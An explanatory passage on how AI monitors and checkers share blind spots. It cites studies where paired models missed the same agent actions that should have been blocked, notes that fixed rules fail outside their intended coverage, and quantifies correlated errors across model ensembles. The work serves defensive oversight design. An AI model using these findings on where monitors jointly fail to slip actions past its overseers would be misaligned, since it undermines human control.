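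Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often paired checkers miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two Anthropic models each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. When Yang paired one of those models with a set of fixed rules that missed 13.4% alone, both missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent.

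The rules were less accurate than the second model but complemented the first model better, presumably because they match patterns in the text rather than interpret it. They were useful only for the kinds of action they were written to cover, and they missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing actions outside that range. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt to the rules.

Other studies find that language models often err together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so the problem may not fade as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that both erred chose the same wrong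 answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models in that study scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation of errors).

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At that correlation, nine votes are worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items.

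Choosing models from different makers helps somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for different models. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which mixing models delivered less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. In the radiology study, replacing the small checker with a stronger model from another company did not reduce errors further.

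Some of this overlap occurs because certain cases are hard for people as well as models, however companies build the models. Anthropic's human testers also caught very few of the commands its classifier had missed. A doctor and a pharmacist who learned the same outdated dose would both approve it.

The second checker should use different information from the first. If a blurred scan makes $4,000 look like $40,000, a second model that reads the same scan may well make the same mistake. A simple comparison with the purchase order would catch the error, as long as the order is right.
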